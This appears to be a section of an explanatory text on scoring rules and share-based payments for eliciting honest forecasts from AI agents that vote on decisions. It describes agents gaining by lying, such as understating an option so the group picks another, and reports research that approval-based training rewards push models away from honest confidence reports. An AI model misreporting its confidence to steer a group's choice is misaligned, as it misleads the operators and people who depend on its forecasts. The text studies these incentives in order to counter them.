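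### When the group sees only the result of its choice

Sometimes the operator can't check how the losing options would have turned out. If agents vote on which of two treatments to give a patient, nobody will learn how the rejected treatment would have worked. Applying a proper scoring rule only to forecasts about the chosen option then gives agents a new reason to lie, because their forecasts help decide which forecasts the operator will score.

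For example, a group might pay an agent for improving the group's estimate of the option it chooses. The group currently gives option A a 0.5 chance of success and option B a 0.85 chance. The agent knows that the true figures are 0.9 and 0.95. If it reports both honestly, the group chooses B and the agent earns an expected (0.95 − 0.85)² = 0.01. If it reports 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, the group chooses A and the agent earns an expected (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. The group gets the worse option and doesn't discover the lie about B because it never tries B.

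Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. Later work by Chen, Kash and colleagues avoids it by sometimes choosing an option at random. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, and the operator divides each score by that chance, as it does with rare audits. The group must therefore sometimes choose an option it believes is worse, which may be unacceptable for a medical treatment. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists other fixes, including compensation, scoring forecasts against a substitute outcome that doesn't depend on the choice, and zero-sum scores that make experts compete.

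In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer keep the rule that the group always follows the recommendation. They show that the operator must then give or sell the expert shares in the result, which pay only if the recommended option goes well. A Brier score would reward the expert for recommending an option that is certain to fail, because its outcome is easy to predict.

Selling shares at a rising price also reveals the expert's confidence. Suppose a full share pays 1 if the option succeeds, and the price per share rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the expert buys more of it. An expert who believes the chance of success is 0.9 buys 0.9 of a share for 0.405. The expected payout is 0.81, so the expected profit is 0.405. Recommending an option with a 0.6 chance would earn only 0.18, and recommending one that is certain to fail would earn nothing. The expert therefore recommends the option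 they think is most likely to succeed, and the size of the purchase shows how likely they think that is.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such payments can elicit only the expected value of the recommended option, not its other features. When the only possible results are success and failure, no information is lost, because the expected value is the chance of success. With several experts, no expert may profit from failure, so nobody can bet against the group's choice. In general, even an agent with no useful information must also receive a positive expected reward.

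Shares give agents a common interest in the group being right, so honesty is their best strategy if the aggregator is optimal and they have no other goal. If an agent also wants its own answer to win, its shares may have to be large. In the earlier example of four voters, the weakest agent's first useful exaggeration raises its answer's chance of winning by 7.8 percentage points and lowers the group's chance of being right by 0.6 points. Shares deter this exaggeration only if they make a right answer from the group worth more than 13 times as much to the agent as a win for its own answer.

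### Does the agent care about the payment?

A language model has no use for money, so payments affect its reports only if its instructions or training make it respond to them. In the six-agent experiment, the payments were numbers in a prompt, and the models mostly responded to them. An agent with other instructions could ignore them.

An operator that trains its own models can use the score as a training reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyzes such rewards and shows that, under suitable conditions, even a model that can state only certain confidence levels does best by choosing the nearest level above or below its true chance of being right. If the levels are multiples of 0.1 and the chance is 0.63, the best report is 0.6 or 0.7.

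Payments can encourage honest confidence reports only if training doesn't also reward influence. Lovén and colleagues show that when the reward combines a Brier score with a benefit from approval, a common form of training pushes a calibrated model away from honest reports, under certain assumptions about how its reports vary. This can happen even if the model doesn't reason about its incentives. Their experiments with open models from three families supported the theory's predictions.

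When another company runs the agent, the payment can be real money, which gives the company a reason to train or instruct its model to report its confidence honestly. The company also has to be willing to pay when charges exceed credits, which happens often if audits are rare. Without a deposit, it could collect the large payments and abandon the account when it owed money.
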